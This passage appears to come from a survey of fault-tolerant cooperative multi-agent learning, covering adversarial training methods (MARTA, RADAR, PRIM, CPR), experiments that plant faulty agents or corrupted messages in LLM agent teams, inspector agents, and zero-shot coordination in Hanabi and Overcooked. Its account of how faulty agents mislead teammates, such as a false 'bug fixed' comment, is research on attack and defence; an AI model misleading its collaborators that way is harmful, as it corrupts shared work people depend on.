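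An experiment that uses the same faults in training and testing measures how well the team has learned to handle those faults. Changing the faulty agent, the fault rate or the faulty behaviour between training and testing shows whether the team can also handle faults it didn't train on.

### Earlier work: replacing team members during training

Phan, Gabor and colleagues trained teams in which a fixed share of the members worked against the rest in *Learning and Testing Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (2020). Their method, ARTS, gives each agent two policies, one that pursues the team's reward and an "antagonist" that tries to minimize it. The method draws a new mixture of the two for each episode. In a team of eight with four antagonists, an agent could face 35 different sets of opponents, but ARTS can produce them all with only 16 policies.

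The test environment was a simulated factory where four or eight agents moved along conveyor belts between machines, completed a list of tasks and left by an exit. Phan and colleagues trained each method 50 times and tested teams against antagonists from other training runs. QMIX teams trained without antagonists never got more than half of their functioning agents through the factory when three-quarters of the team were antagonists. Teams trained with that share of antagonists did much better.

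With eight agents, however, the teams trained against antagonists did worse alongside ordinary cooperative partners. Antagonists had learned to approach other agents and block their way. Normal agents could not tell which agents were antagonists, so they learned to keep away from everyone.

A fixed share of antagonists also has to suit the task. Phan, Belzner and colleagues (2021), in *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition*, found that in a four-agent factory, training with half the team as antagonists was worse than training with none, but in a sixteen-agent factory it was clearly better. Their method, RADAR, picks the share at random throughout training. It adds up the agents' individual values, as VDN does, which works for any number of agents.

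They also tested every team with the same set of unfamiliar partners and antagonists, and compared the methods on their worst result. RADAR's worst result was the best in three of four settings and tied with those of three ordinary methods in the fourth. The ordinary methods' worst results were especially poor in the sixteen-agent factory. A larger team should have more spare capacity to cover for a failed member, but the extra agents help only if the team has learned to use them that way.

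### MARTA: learning when and whom to break

ARTS and RADAR replace agents for a whole episode. MARTA, the method that Mguni and colleagues presented at the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, breaks them at selected moments. It adds two learners to the team during training. The Switcher decides when a fault occurs and which agent it affects, and the Adversary controls the broken agent. Each training step runs as follows:

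1. Every agent proposes its usual action, and the Adversary proposes a faulty action for each agent.
2. The Switcher picks 0, for no fault, or the number of one agent.
3. If it picks agent i, the Adversary's action replaces agent i's action. The other agents act as usual.
4. The team receives the reward r, the Adversary receives −r, and the Switcher receives −r minus a cost c if it broke an agent.

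One version of the algorithm lets a fault continue into later steps. Under the listed settings, the fault ends with a probability of at least 0.5 at each step, so it lasts at most two steps on average unless the Switcher renews it. After training, the designers remove the Switcher and the Adversary, and the team runs as fast as an ordinary one.

In their conference slides, Mguni and colleagues argue that an adversary active at every step teaches excessive caution, because real faults are rare and many do little damage. Training with a constant fault ignores what happens when there is no fault, much as ordinary training ignores what happens after one. A plan that relies on a teammate therefore never succeeds during training, even if that teammate would work perfectly 99% of the time. In Traffic Junction, where agents must cross a grid of roads without colliding, a driver trained among drivers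 who are always erratic has good reason to wait at every crossing.

In the theory, the cost c makes the Switcher selective, so it breaks an agent only if the expected loss to the team exceeds c. In Traffic Junction, the trained Switcher concentrated its faults at crossings, entrances and exits. In SimpleTag, a pursuit task, Mguni and colleagues replaced the Switcher with a random trigger, and the resulting teams did much worse, which suggests that the timing of faults matters.

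### What the cost does to the team

The assembly-line example, in which a fault costs the line 10 points and the separate workers 2, shows how c shapes behaviour.

| Cost c | When the Switcher causes a fault | Line earns | Separate workers earn | Team learns to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Always | 0 | 6 | Work separately |
| 2 to 10 | Only on the line | 0 | 8 | Work separately |
| Above 10 | Never | 10 | 8 | Form the line |

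So c limits how much damage a single fault may do, much like a cap on one-step power, and does not represent how often faults occur. A designer who expects a fault in 5% of episodes should choose the line, but any c below 10 leads to separate work. For c between 2 and 10, the only faults the separate workers meet in training are those the Switcher causes while exploring, so they get little practice at handling one.

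Because a good value of c can be hard to choose, Mguni and colleagues also offer MARTA-B, which gives the Switcher a fixed budget of n faults. The algorithm adds the number of remaining faults to the state, so the Switcher can save them for when they do the most harm. If the agents can also see this counter, the problem of trust after failure returns, because they have no reason to guard against faults once it reaches zero.

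### The minimax result and its assumptions

Mguni and colleagues prove that the game between the team and the Switcher has a single value in every state:

v*(s) = min over g of ( max over π of v(s | π, g) ) = max over π of ( min over g of v(s | π, g) )

where g is the Switcher's policy, π is the team's joint policy, and the Adversary always plays its best response. The equality means that neither side gains from knowing the other's policy in advance. The proof rewrites the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that follow. Because of discounting, each application of this rule shrinks the gap between any two sets of estimates by at least the factor γ, so repeated application leads to the same answer from any starting point. A form of Q-learning converges to it too.

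The proof assumes that the environment's dynamics are ergodic, which roughly means that long-run averages do not depend on where the process starts. It also assumes that rewards have a finite mean square and that the Switcher intervenes only a finite number of times. The last assumption is hard to reconcile with the first, because under ergodic dynamics the team keeps returning to the same states, and a Switcher that breaks an agent in one of them would keep doing so forever. Tasks that end after a set time avoid this conflict in practice.

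The convergence results cover tables of values and linear approximations. Mguni and colleagues say these results do not extend directly to the deep networks used in the experiments.

The formula in the proof can also overestimate how well the healthy agents will do, because it lets them choose their actions after the faulty one. In Sun and Wang's game, for example, two agents earn 1 point if their choices differ. A healthy agent that sees its faulty partner's choice first can always earn the point, so under this formula the fault does no harm. But the agents actually act at the same time, so a healthy agent can guarantee only an expected 0.5 points.

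### Gains over ordinary training

Mguni and colleagues compared the final returns of QMIX teams trained with and without MARTA while faults occurred, and reported standard deviations over three training runs.

| Task | QMIX | QMIX with MARTA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic Junction | −54.2 ± 1.1 | −48.2 ± 4.7 | 11.1% |
| SimpleTag | 395.3 ± 14.8 | 479.8 ± 26.2 | 21.4% |
| Level-Based Foraging | 0.65 ± 0.28 | 0.94 ± 0.04 | 44.6% |
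| StarCraft, 3m | 1.14 ± 0.53 | 2.45 ± 0.46 | 114.9% |
| StarCraft, 8m | 4.18 ± 0.36 | 4.57 ± 0.45 | 9.3% |

All five differences favour MARTA, but three runs are too few to establish most of them. In a t-test on these figures, only the gains in SimpleTag and on the 3m map are significant at the 5% level. In foraging, the ordinary teams varied so much between runs that one or two bad runs could account for much of the gap.

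The largest percentage also starts from a very low base. StarCraft experiments usually scale the reward so that a win is worth about 20. The attack by Lin and colleagues used this scale, and teams that lost every battle still earned more than 9. If the same scale applies here, a team with a return of 2.45 is losing badly, and MARTA only somewhat improved a team that had little chance of winning.

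The choice of checkpoint raises another doubt. According to the main text, Mguni and colleagues tested each team every 10,000 steps and reported its best checkpoint, but according to the appendix, the final returns average the last five checkpoints. Picking the best of many noisy scores overstates the performance of every method, especially those whose scores vary most. Averaging the last five avoids most of this bias, so the figures in the table are more reliable than the best-checkpoint results.

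MARTA also improved VDN teams by 37.8% in Traffic Junction and 116.7% on the 3m map. In SimpleTag, MADDPG with MARTA did better than both ordinary MADDPG and M3DDPG, which treats all partners as hostile.

### Faults that stay put and faults that move

MARTA was compared with EIR-MAPPO, whose agents estimate from behaviour which teammate is bad, under two patterns of failure. When one fixed agent failed with a constant probability in both training and testing, the two methods performed about equally well. When any agent could fail at any step during testing, MARTA did better in all four environments. Its teams had fewer collisions in Traffic Junction and fewer failures in foraging, caught more targets in SimpleTag, and concentrated their fire better in StarCraft.

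A likely reason is that EIR-MAPPO assumes a faulty teammate stays faulty for the whole episode. If the fault moves to another agent at the next step, the team still treats the first agent as faulty, even though it now works. MARTA's Switcher can make a different agent malfunction at each step, so MARTA teams have trained with faults that move between agents.

The moving faults therefore suit MARTA's assumptions better than EIR-MAPPO's. A teammate that crashes permanently after ten steps, or a trained traitor, would favour a method that tracks which agent misbehaved. Mguni and colleagues also describe MARTA as a method for equipment faults and EIR-MAPPO as one for deliberate deception.

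### Faulty members in teams of language models

Researchers now run similar experiments on teams of large language model agents. Each agent has a role, such as programmer or tester, and the agents work together by exchanging text.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put one faulty agent into each of six LLM-based multi-agent systems built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, without warning the other agents. They either rewrote the faulty agent's instructions so that it would make subtle mistakes, or intercepted its messages and replaced some lines with errors.

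The average loss varied with how the agents were connected. Systems that passed work down a chain lost 23.7 points out of 100, systems in which all agents talked to one another lost 10.5, and hierarchical systems lost 5.5. Huang and colleagues attribute the smaller loss in hierarchical systems to a senior agent that sees several versions of an answer and can reject a bad one. They tested only two systems per structure, so other differences between the systems may also have contributed.

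The task mattered about as much. Scores fell by 22.6 points on code generation and 4.7 on translation, since one wrong line can break a program while a slightly wrong word leaves most of a sentence intact. Errors of meaning did more damage than syntax errors, which are easier to spot. A comment claiming a bug had been fixed could persuade the other agents to accept the faulty code. On the coding task, a faulty agent that gave instructions did more harm than one that carried them out.

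Hierarchy gave no such protection in a much larger experiment. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran more than 29,000 trials in which they dropped, delayed or corrupted messages between working agents. Under these faults, flat teams completed 53.0% of their tasks, compared with 3.3% for sequential teams and 3.2% for hierarchical ones. Almost all of the difference arose when an agent passed its evidence to the agent that would check it or make the decision. In flat teams, the evidence could often arrive by another route.

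This explains why the two studies rank hierarchies differently. The judge in Huang and colleagues' hierarchies could compare several answers, whereas a hierarchy with a single path to the top is as fragile as a chain. In the same set of faulty trials, switching to a flat structure, which provides spare routes, rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of the failures, while changing the language model rescued 0.2% to 4.5%.

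Crashes are even harder for systems that cannot replace a member. *PANDA* (2026) tested teams in which at least one agent crashed during every task, with a crash probability of 0.5 per step. None of the three existing systems it tested completed any task. One could not detect a crash until a subtask timed out. The crash rate is far higher than any working system would face, so the result shows that these systems lack a recovery mechanism but does not indicate how often they would fail in use.

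At the other extreme, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report high accuracy with 85.7% of the agents faulty (about six in seven). Their method gives more weight to messages from agents that are more confident in their answers. A simple majority vote would fail with so many faulty agents, so the method depends on faulty agents being less confident than sound ones, and agents that lie confidently would be a harder test.

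### Trained teams and prompted teams

The language-model teams in these fault experiments consisted of existing models prompted to play assigned roles, and their designers decided which members would communicate with each other. The members were not trained together for the task, whereas the MARTA, ARTS and RADAR teams learned their behaviour together from a reward that depended on every member's actions.

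The losses therefore have different causes. Joint training can make agents rely on their partners' habits. In a prompted team, the dependence comes mostly from the workflow a person designed. A 23.7-point loss in a chain of prompted agents shows how much a fragile workflow can reduce performance, but it is not evidence that training on a shared reward produces fragile teams. Prompted agents can also use general knowledge to recognise a teammate's mistake. StarCraft agents lack that knowledge because they are trained only in the game.

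Some language-model teams do learn together. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) trains agents by reinforcement learning on the reward

r_i = α × r_team + r_i,local

where α sets the weight on the team's result. For a programmer and a tester, the team reward is the share of a trusted set of tests that the finished program passes. *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (2025) goes further towards the standard cooperative setting, with a Dec-POMDP and a central trainer. Such teams would allow a direct comparison. An experimenter could break the tester before and after joint training and see whether the programmer had come to depend on it more.

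### The effect of adding a checker

Huang and colleagues tried two remedies. For "Challenger", they instructed every agent to question the messages it receives. For "Inspector", they added an agent that reads and corrects all messages. These are the percentages of programming problems solved by Self-collaboration, a chain of three agents.

| Condition | No remedy | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
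|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faulty agent | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Faulty instructions | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Errors added to messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

With both remedies, the team regained 96.4% of the performance it had lost to the agent with faulty instructions, and the remedies did almost no harm when every agent worked properly. But the problems were short, the errors were artificial, and the Inspector never failed.

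Checkers do much worse on mistakes that agents make by themselves. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that models reviewing a finished program barely beat chance at judging whether it was correct. Agents recovered far better when someone who had run the program told them what was wrong. Telling an agent once which tests had failed helped as much as about three rounds of insisting that something was wrong. A checker therefore helps most when it has evidence that the worker lacked.

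That evidence can also be lost in transit. Zhou and colleagues found that 20.7% of the failures with complete records gave no immediate sign of trouble, and the figure rose to 76.2% when only part of a message had arrived. Recovery worked only if an undamaged route to the lost evidence remained.

A team may not correct an error even after an agent notices it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failures in language-model teams where no one had deliberately introduced a fault. In most of them, the record contained enough evidence to stop the run before it failed. An agent detected the error in about a third of the runs, but the team did not remove it in any of those runs.

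## Experiments that penalise dependence on a partner

Most of the training methods described so far expose a team to failures so that it learns to cope with them. Li and Dennis instead change the agents' objective by subtracting λ times a partner's one-step power from the task reward. One of their two algorithms for this objective applies the penalty indirectly, through simulated failures, and the other calculates it at every step.

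### Two ways to apply the penalty

Sample Based Power Regularization (SBPR) trains agents with partners that occasionally do the worst possible thing:

1. At the start of an episode, the algorithm picks one agent as the ego agent and one partner that may turn harmful.
2. At each step, with probability λ, it replaces the partner's action with the one that harms the ego agent most.
3. Only the ego agent learns from the episode.

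Under SBPR, the ego agent learns to avoid situations where a partner could do a lot of damage because it receives less reward in them, so the method never has to calculate power. SBPR picks the timing of faults at random, whereas MARTA learns when a fault would do the most damage.

Power Regularization via Intrinsic Motivation (PRIM) adds a penalty to the ego agent's reward at every step:

1. All agents act normally, which gives the reward r and the next state s′.
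2. The algorithm returns the simulator to the previous state and repeats the step with the partner's most harmful action. This gives the reward r_adv and the state s′_adv.
3. It estimates the partner's power as [r + γV(s′)] − [r_adv + γV(s′_adv)], where V is the ego agent's estimate of its future return.
4. It subtracts λ times this estimate from the ego agent's reward.

PRIM needs a resettable simulator because the two outcomes are comparable only if they start from the same state. Li and Dennis suggest that a learned model of the environment might eventually replace the simulator.

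The two methods apply the same average penalty, but SBPR's is much noisier when λ is small. Suppose a harmful action would take D points from the ego agent. Under SBPR, the agent loses D with probability λ and nothing otherwise, so its average loss is λD, with a standard deviation of D√(λ(1 − λ)). The standard deviation is 1.7 times the average at λ = 0.25 and 100 times the average at λ = 0.0001. At λ = 0.0001, an estimate of the average penalty from 10,000 such steps would have a standard error as large as the average itself. PRIM subtracts λD every time, which avoids this noise, but any error in its estimate of D causes an error in the penalty.

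### Estimating the worst action and its cost

Finding the most harmful action by trying them all is easy with six actions and impractical with thousands. Each agent therefore trains an adversarial model of each partner. The model acts for one step, and its reward is the loss it causes:

V(s) − r_adv − γV(s′_adv)

The first term corrects for differences between starting states. Without it, an adversary that started just before a delivery would score badly whatever it did, and it would be hard for the learning algorithm to separate the effect of the adversary's choices from the effect of its starting state.

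V also saves the algorithm from playing every alternative out to the end of the episode. When Li and Dennis removed this shortcut, PRIM completed only 2 million agent steps in the time allowed and earned no reward.

Training episodes also started from random states. An Overcooked agent has to complete a long series of actions before it receives any reward, and starting near the end lets it learn to deliver a soup before it learns to cook one. Random starts matter even more for the power estimate. A well-trained team never spoils a soup, so without random starts V would have to extrapolate how much reward the team loses when a soup is spoiled, and PRIM's penalty depends on that estimate.

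The learned adversary made little difference to the results in Overcooked, where an exhaustive search over six actions did about as well. Removing V(s) from the adversary's reward made it worse at choosing when to spoil a soup, but did not reduce the team's final score. The learned adversary and the V(s) term may matter more in larger tasks.

### Tests in small games

Li and Dennis first used two games small enough to calculate the best action. One was the larger Attack-Defense game, where the best choice depends on λ. The other, Coin Division, has four agents. A divider distributes five coins among six bins, each with a fixed set of owners. If all the owners of a bin accept, each receives the number of coins in it multiplied by the number of owners. If any owner refuses, the coins in that bin are lost. The divider owns one bin alone and shares two others with one partner each. The partners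 accept 90% of the time.

Both algorithms found the best action at every value of λ tested between 0 and 1. The Attack-Defense game is the stronger test, because Coin Division may not have required the divider to give up any reward. A coin in the divider's own bin is worth 1, and a coin in a shared bin is worth 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 on average. The partner who shares the bin has a power of 1.8 per coin, or 0.6 when averaged over all three partners. After the penalty, a shared coin is worth 1.8 − 0.6λ, which is more than 1 for any λ below 1.33, including every value tested.

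### A kitchen with a shared pot

The main experiment uses an Overcooked layout called Close-Pot-Far-Pot. One agent can reach only onions and the other only tomatoes, and a soup needs three of the same ingredient. Each agent has a private pot, and there is a closer pot in the middle that both can use. A soup earns 20 points and an episode lasts 105 steps, which leaves three main strategies:

| Strategy | Soups per episode |
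|---|---|
| One agent uses the shared pot, the other its private pot | 9 |
| Both use their private pots | 8 |
| Assembly line at the shared pot | 7 |

The assembly line is the slowest option here, so the tempting but risky choice is the shared pot. If the onion agent uses it, the tomato agent passes close by while carrying a tomato to its own pot. If the tomato agent mistakenly takes the "interact" action at that moment, it ruins the onion soup.

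Li and Dennis set λ to 0.25 and trained each method five times. After training, they measured power accurately by trying every action and playing out the consequences. The power figures below are totals over an episode, and the ± values are standard deviations.

| Training | Task return | Power over agent 0 | Power over agent 1 | Objective, agent 0 | Objective, agent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
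| Task reward only | 104.9 ± 0.2 | 217.1 ± 47.9 | 203.8 ± 26.1 | 50.6 | 53.9 |
| SBPR | 94.2 ± 0.0 | 118.4 ± 40.3 | 71.1 ± 13.8 | 64.6 | 76.4 |
| PRIM | 94.4 ± 0.1 | 86.0 ± 9.2 | 76.6 ± 18.6 | 72.9 | 75.2 |

Nine soups are worth 180 points, so the returns are probably discounted. With γ = 0.99, nine evenly spaced soups would be worth about 105 and eight about 92, which suggests that the ordinary team used the shared pot and the penalised teams used their private ones.

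For agent 0, the objective is 104.9 − 0.25 × 217.1 = 50.6 under ordinary training and 94.4 − 0.25 × 86.0 = 72.9 under PRIM. PRIM lowers return by 10.5 and power by 131.1, and at λ = 0.25 the reduction in power adds 32.8 to the objective. PRIM also beats SBPR for agent 0, but SBPR's results vary so much that five runs are too few to establish the difference.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often partners fail. PRIM's behaviour is better for agent 0 only if λ is above 10.5/131.1 = 0.08, or roughly eight worst-possible actions by the partner in every 105-step episode. An average step in the ordinary team has a power of about 2, so a single bad action at a random moment loses far fewer points than the 10.5 that PRIM gives up in every episode. The experiment shows that the algorithm can optimise its objective, but in this kitchen a designer who expects only occasional random mistakes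 should keep the shared pot.

Some power probably remains under PRIM because the agents share their reward, so a partner that wastes a step on its own soup also reduces the ego agent's reward. Separate pots protect an agent's work from interference, but its reward still depends on its partner's output.

### When one mistake is catastrophic

A variant called Explosion uses the same layout, but mixing the two ingredients causes an explosion and a loss of 100,000 points. Li and Dennis set λ to 0.0001, so each step at which a partner could cause an explosion carries a penalty of about 10 points.

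| Training | Task return | Power over agent 0 | Power over agent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 104.7 ± 0.4 | 139,950 ± 171,647 | 242,364 ± 182,484 |
| SBPR | 105.0 ± 0.0 | 297,351 ± 148,585 | 78,370 ± 156,414 |
| SBPR, partner always interacts | 65.5 ± 16.2 | 174 ± 176 | 218 ± 213 |
| PRIM | 94.2 ± 0.0 | 138 ± 3 | 132 ± 41 |

The ordinary team's power figures vary greatly between training runs because a different agent may end up using the shared pot in each run, and that agent bears nearly all the risk. The average total over both agents is more stable, and it shows that SBPR left the danger almost unchanged. The total is about 382,000 for ordinary training and 376,000 for SBPR, and each is equivalent to about four steps per episode at which one wrong action would cause an explosion.

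At λ = 0.0001, SBPR replaces an action in only about one episode in 95, and most replacements happen when no explosion is possible. Li and Dennis had to tune SBPR heavily even to get this result. With some settings the agents ignored power, and with others they settled on an assembly line that avoided explosions but produced less than PRIM's strategy.

SBPR also depended on a weak adversary early in training, which gave the agents time to learn to cook before explosions became common. When Li and Dennis replaced the learned adversary with one that always chose "interact", power fell to around 200 but the return dropped to 65.5. This version had only three training runs.

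PRIM alone removed the risk with only a modest loss, the same 10.5 points as in the ordinary kitchen. Here the loss is worthwhile even if partners are very reliable. The ordinary team's average power is about 191,000 per agent, so the break-even rate is 10.5/191,000 worst-possible actions per step, or about one in 170 episodes.

All the Overcooked results come from a single layout with two agents that both see the full state. Li and Dennis measured what a partner could do by choosing one bad action, but they never paired their trained agents with a partner that stayed broken or pursued a different reward. These experiments therefore do not test their claim about changed incentives.

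### Extending the penalty to messages

*Robust Coordination under Misaligned Communication via Power Regularization* (Piazza, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) took up that missing test for teams that communicate. Its method, Communicative Power Regularization (CPR), defines a partner's power as the loss it could cause by choosing both a harmful action and a harmful message. With several partners, CPR penalises the largest power instead of the average. In Coin Division, this would give the divider a reason, which averaging does not, to spread its coins over both shared bins so that no single partner could destroy them all.

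The largest gains came in Grid Coverage, where agents earn a point for each new cell they visit on a 24 × 24 map. Some agents were adversaries that used the communication channel to disrupt the others. These are the cooperative agents' average scores over 100 trials.

| Adversaries | Cooperative agents | Without CPR | With CPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 218.8 | 257.7 |
| 2 | 4 | 93.6 | 204.9 |
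| 3 | 3 | 33.5 | 188.9 |

The benefit also carried over to larger teams without retraining. With 18 agents on each side, CPR raised the score from 61.9 to 232.7, but it made hardly any difference with 6 adversaries and 30 cooperative agents. Five CPR agents with no adversary scored higher with communication than without it, so the agents had not simply learned to ignore messages.

CPR also trains the team on adversarial messages, so some of the gain may come from that exposure rather than from the penalty. Training a team on the same messages without the penalty would separate the two effects.

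In Predator-Prey, three predators search for a prey on a small grid. A team trained without CPR succeeded every time under normal conditions and 84% of the time with communication switched off. It never succeeded in a competitive version, where the reward for reaching the prey shrinks as more predators arrive. A team trained with CPR succeeded every time in all three conditions. Piazza and colleagues do not explain whether any predators were retrained under the competitive reward. Changing a reward does not alter the behaviour of agents that have stopped learning, so the drop to zero may have a cause other than changed incentives.

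The drawback of CPR is clearest in a game with two doors. An agent called Red should open the red door no later than an agent called Blue opens the blue one. The reward for finishing at step t is 1/(t − 1), and a message tells Blue whether Red is cooperative or has the opposite reward. A team that trusts the message finishes in two steps and earns 1. Blue can also follow a safer sequence that doesn't depend on the message, but this takes three steps and earns 0.5.

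With misleading messages, Blue earned 0.368 after ordinary training and 0.497 after CPR. Piazza and colleagues call the CPR strategy slightly more cautious, but its extra step halves the reward when the message is true. If q is the probability of a misleading message, Blue's expected reward is 1 − 0.632q after ordinary training and about 0.5 after CPR. CPR therefore gives the higher expected reward only when q is above roughly 0.8.

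Their λ of 0.75 in this game is also not comparable with Li and Dennis's λ. The implementation adds λ times the reward under attack to the normal reward, so the reward under attack gets 0.75/1.75, or 43%, of the total weight. Under the original definition, it would get 75%.

Not all messages deserve the same suspicion. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) distinguishes reliable links from those that delay, distort or lose messages, and changes the shared reward to

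r + α × (dependence on reliable messages) − β × (dependence on unreliable messages)

where α and β are weights, and dependence is the mutual information between a message and the receiver's action. This suits an underwater robot whose signal fades with distance. It could backfire with a hijacked robot that sends false messages over a perfect link, because the reward would encourage its teammates to rely on them.

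*Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (2025) trains an adversary to find and block the most important communication channels, then retrains the team with those channels blocked. The method does not judge which messages are true. The team has to spread its dependence over more channels, so losing any one of them should matter less.

### Penalising reactions instead of losses

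Agents in teams without a communication channel can still be misled by what they see their teammates do. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* proposes a method called MIR3, which discourages agents from reacting too strongly to their histories. The training reward becomes

r − λ I(h; a)

where I(h; a) is the mutual information between the agents' histories and their actions. A faulty teammate changes what the others observe, and agents whose actions depend less on those observations are harder to lead astray. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, this objective is a lower bound on a combination of normal performance and performance under the worst attack.

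The tests covered six StarCraft tasks and a task in which ten robots had to gather in one place. The experimenters gave each StarCraft team an extra unit, because losing one to the attacker would have made the battles unwinnable. MIR3 did better than the other defences against attackers trained on the finished teams. MIR3 units kept concentrating their fire, while units trained with other defences followed the unit the attacker controlled or stopped coordinating. On real robots, MIR3's average reward was 14.29% higher than that of the best alternative. Training with MIR3 took only 3% to 17% longer than ordinary training.

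The penalty has to be small. In one StarCraft task, values of λ up to 0.0005 improved robustness and slightly improved normal performance. Larger values ruined both, because an agent that barely responds to its history can't respond to the enemy either.

MIR3 and PRIM also target different weaknesses. An Overcooked agent may use about as much information from its history when it cooks in the shared pot as when it cooks in its private one. MIR3's penalty would then be nearly the same for both pots, even though a partner has much more power over the agent at the shared one. However, MIR3 can discourage an agent from following a traitor across a battlefield over many steps, while PRIM's penalty counts only one deviation at a time.

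### Influence as a harm and as a goal

An agent can also lose influence because other agents cooperate with each other. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied an AI assistant that helps a user in a grid world while a bystander pursues separate goals. They measured the bystander's empowerment as the mutual information between the bystander's actions and the state three steps later. The bystander's empowerment was lower than with a randomly acting assistant in 27% to 96% of the layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective. The highest figure came from an assistant that inferred the user's goal and could freeze the bystander.

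Yang and colleagues then trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced the bystander's empowerment, the new objective increased it in 52% and had no significant effect in the rest. The user earned less reward as a result, so protecting one party's independence again reduced performance on the original task. However, this setting is not a cooperative team, because only the assistant learns and the two people have different goals.

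Much of the research on influence in cooperative teams aims to increase that influence. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives agents extra reward for actions that change the state more than their usual actions would, with more weight on the more influential parts of the state. *MAGIC* (2026) points out that an agent can strongly affect its teammates and still lower the team's return, so it rewards influence selectively.

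Too little dependence is also a problem when agents work with people. *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) found that agents trained for human-AI teamwork often failed to recognise or respond to a partner's cooperative signals, especially when the task could be done without cooperation. The paper proposes adding a measure of interdependence to the reward. Close-Pot-Far-Pot is such a task, and this proposal could conflict with PRIM there, because rewarding interdependence may lead agents to use the shared pot that PRIM trains them to avoid.

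## Experiments with partners whose habits or incentives differ

A partner can reduce a team's performance without malfunctioning or trying to cause harm. Two agents in a kitchen task may both be rewarded for serving soup and still keep colliding, because one learned to move clockwise and the other anticlockwise. A partner may also be rewarded for something else, such as keeping its battery charged. Experiments with faults and attackers cover neither case well.

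### Conventions that only one team knows

Most cooperative teams learn in self-play, where agents train together and are then tested with the same partners. Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) used cross-play in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* to study zero-shot coordination, where an agent has to work with a new partner without any practice together.

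The lever game in "Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination reduces the problem to one choice. Two players each pick one of ten levers without communicating. If they pick the same lever, they score 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they pick different levers, they score nothing. A self-play team settles on one of the 1-point levers and scores 1 point every time. But nothing distinguishes these nine levers from one another, so agents from separate runs match only one time in nine and score about 0.11 on average. Two agents that both pick the 0.9 lever score 0.9, even if they were trained separately.

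Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), the return with the agent's own training partner, so it always prefers 1 point to 0.9. Other-play, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, instead maximises

E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine 1-point levers. An agent that picks one of them meets a partner that may have picked any of the nine, so the choice is worth 1/9. No shuffle moves the 0.9 lever, so that choice is worth 0.9. In larger games, the algorithm gives each agent its own random relabelling at the start of every training episode, which prevents the team from agreeing on arbitrary labels.

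Li and Dennis suggest that power regularisation may help agents work with unknown teammates if designers combine it with methods of this kind. The lever game shows why the penalty would not be enough by itself. If the partner pulls the wrong lever, the ego agent loses 1 point when the team uses a 1-point lever and 0.9 points when it uses the 0.9-point lever. After the penalty, the levers are worth 1 − λ and 0.9(1 − λ), so the agent still prefers a 1-point lever for any λ below 1.

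Other-play has two main limits. First, the designer must already know the game's symmetries, and Cui, Hu and colleagues point out in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) that these are computationally hard to find. Second, the argument that other-play is optimal assumes that the partner's designer uses it too. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) also calls the original proof informal. Cui and colleagues avoid the need for symmetries by training a series of agents, each of which learns to respond to the agent one level below it. Hu and colleagues had tried the same idea but never scored much above 2 points out of 25 in cross-play. Cui and colleagues made it competitive by training all the levels at once.

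### Hanabi, with other agents and with people

Those scores come from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and must rely on hints. A perfect score is 25. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, all based on a strong self-play algorithm called SAD (simplified action decoder). Two of the methods also trained the agents to predict which cards are playable.

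| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The differences in the second column cannot be predicted from the first. Ordinary SAD agents had developed private codes. One agent hinted a certain colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but an agent from another run treated the same hint as an instruction to play the second card.

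Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew the game but were not experts. Each played once with an other-play agent and once with a published self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two.

The self-play agent in this test had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in random seed. Its score dropped to 9.15 with the players, partly because of their limited skill, but similar players did much better with the other-play agent. Cross-play between nearly identical training runs can therefore make an agent look far more compatible than it is.

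Researchers also build substitutes for human partners, because tests with people are slow and expensive. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) trained agents on a large set of human games to play Hanabi like people. They released only 3,079 of the games, to encourage methods that need little human data, and kept the agents on their own server so that nobody could train with them.

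### People in the kitchen

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) introduced the Overcooked environment in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, a study of human partners. They asked whether self-play, which had produced agents that beat experts at Go and StarCraft, would also produce good teammates. In a competitive game, an opponent's mistake can only help. In one of their examples, an agent that prepares for the worst expects 3 points and gets 7 when its opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative version, an agent that relies on its partner to play well expects 8 points and gets 1 when the partner doesn't.

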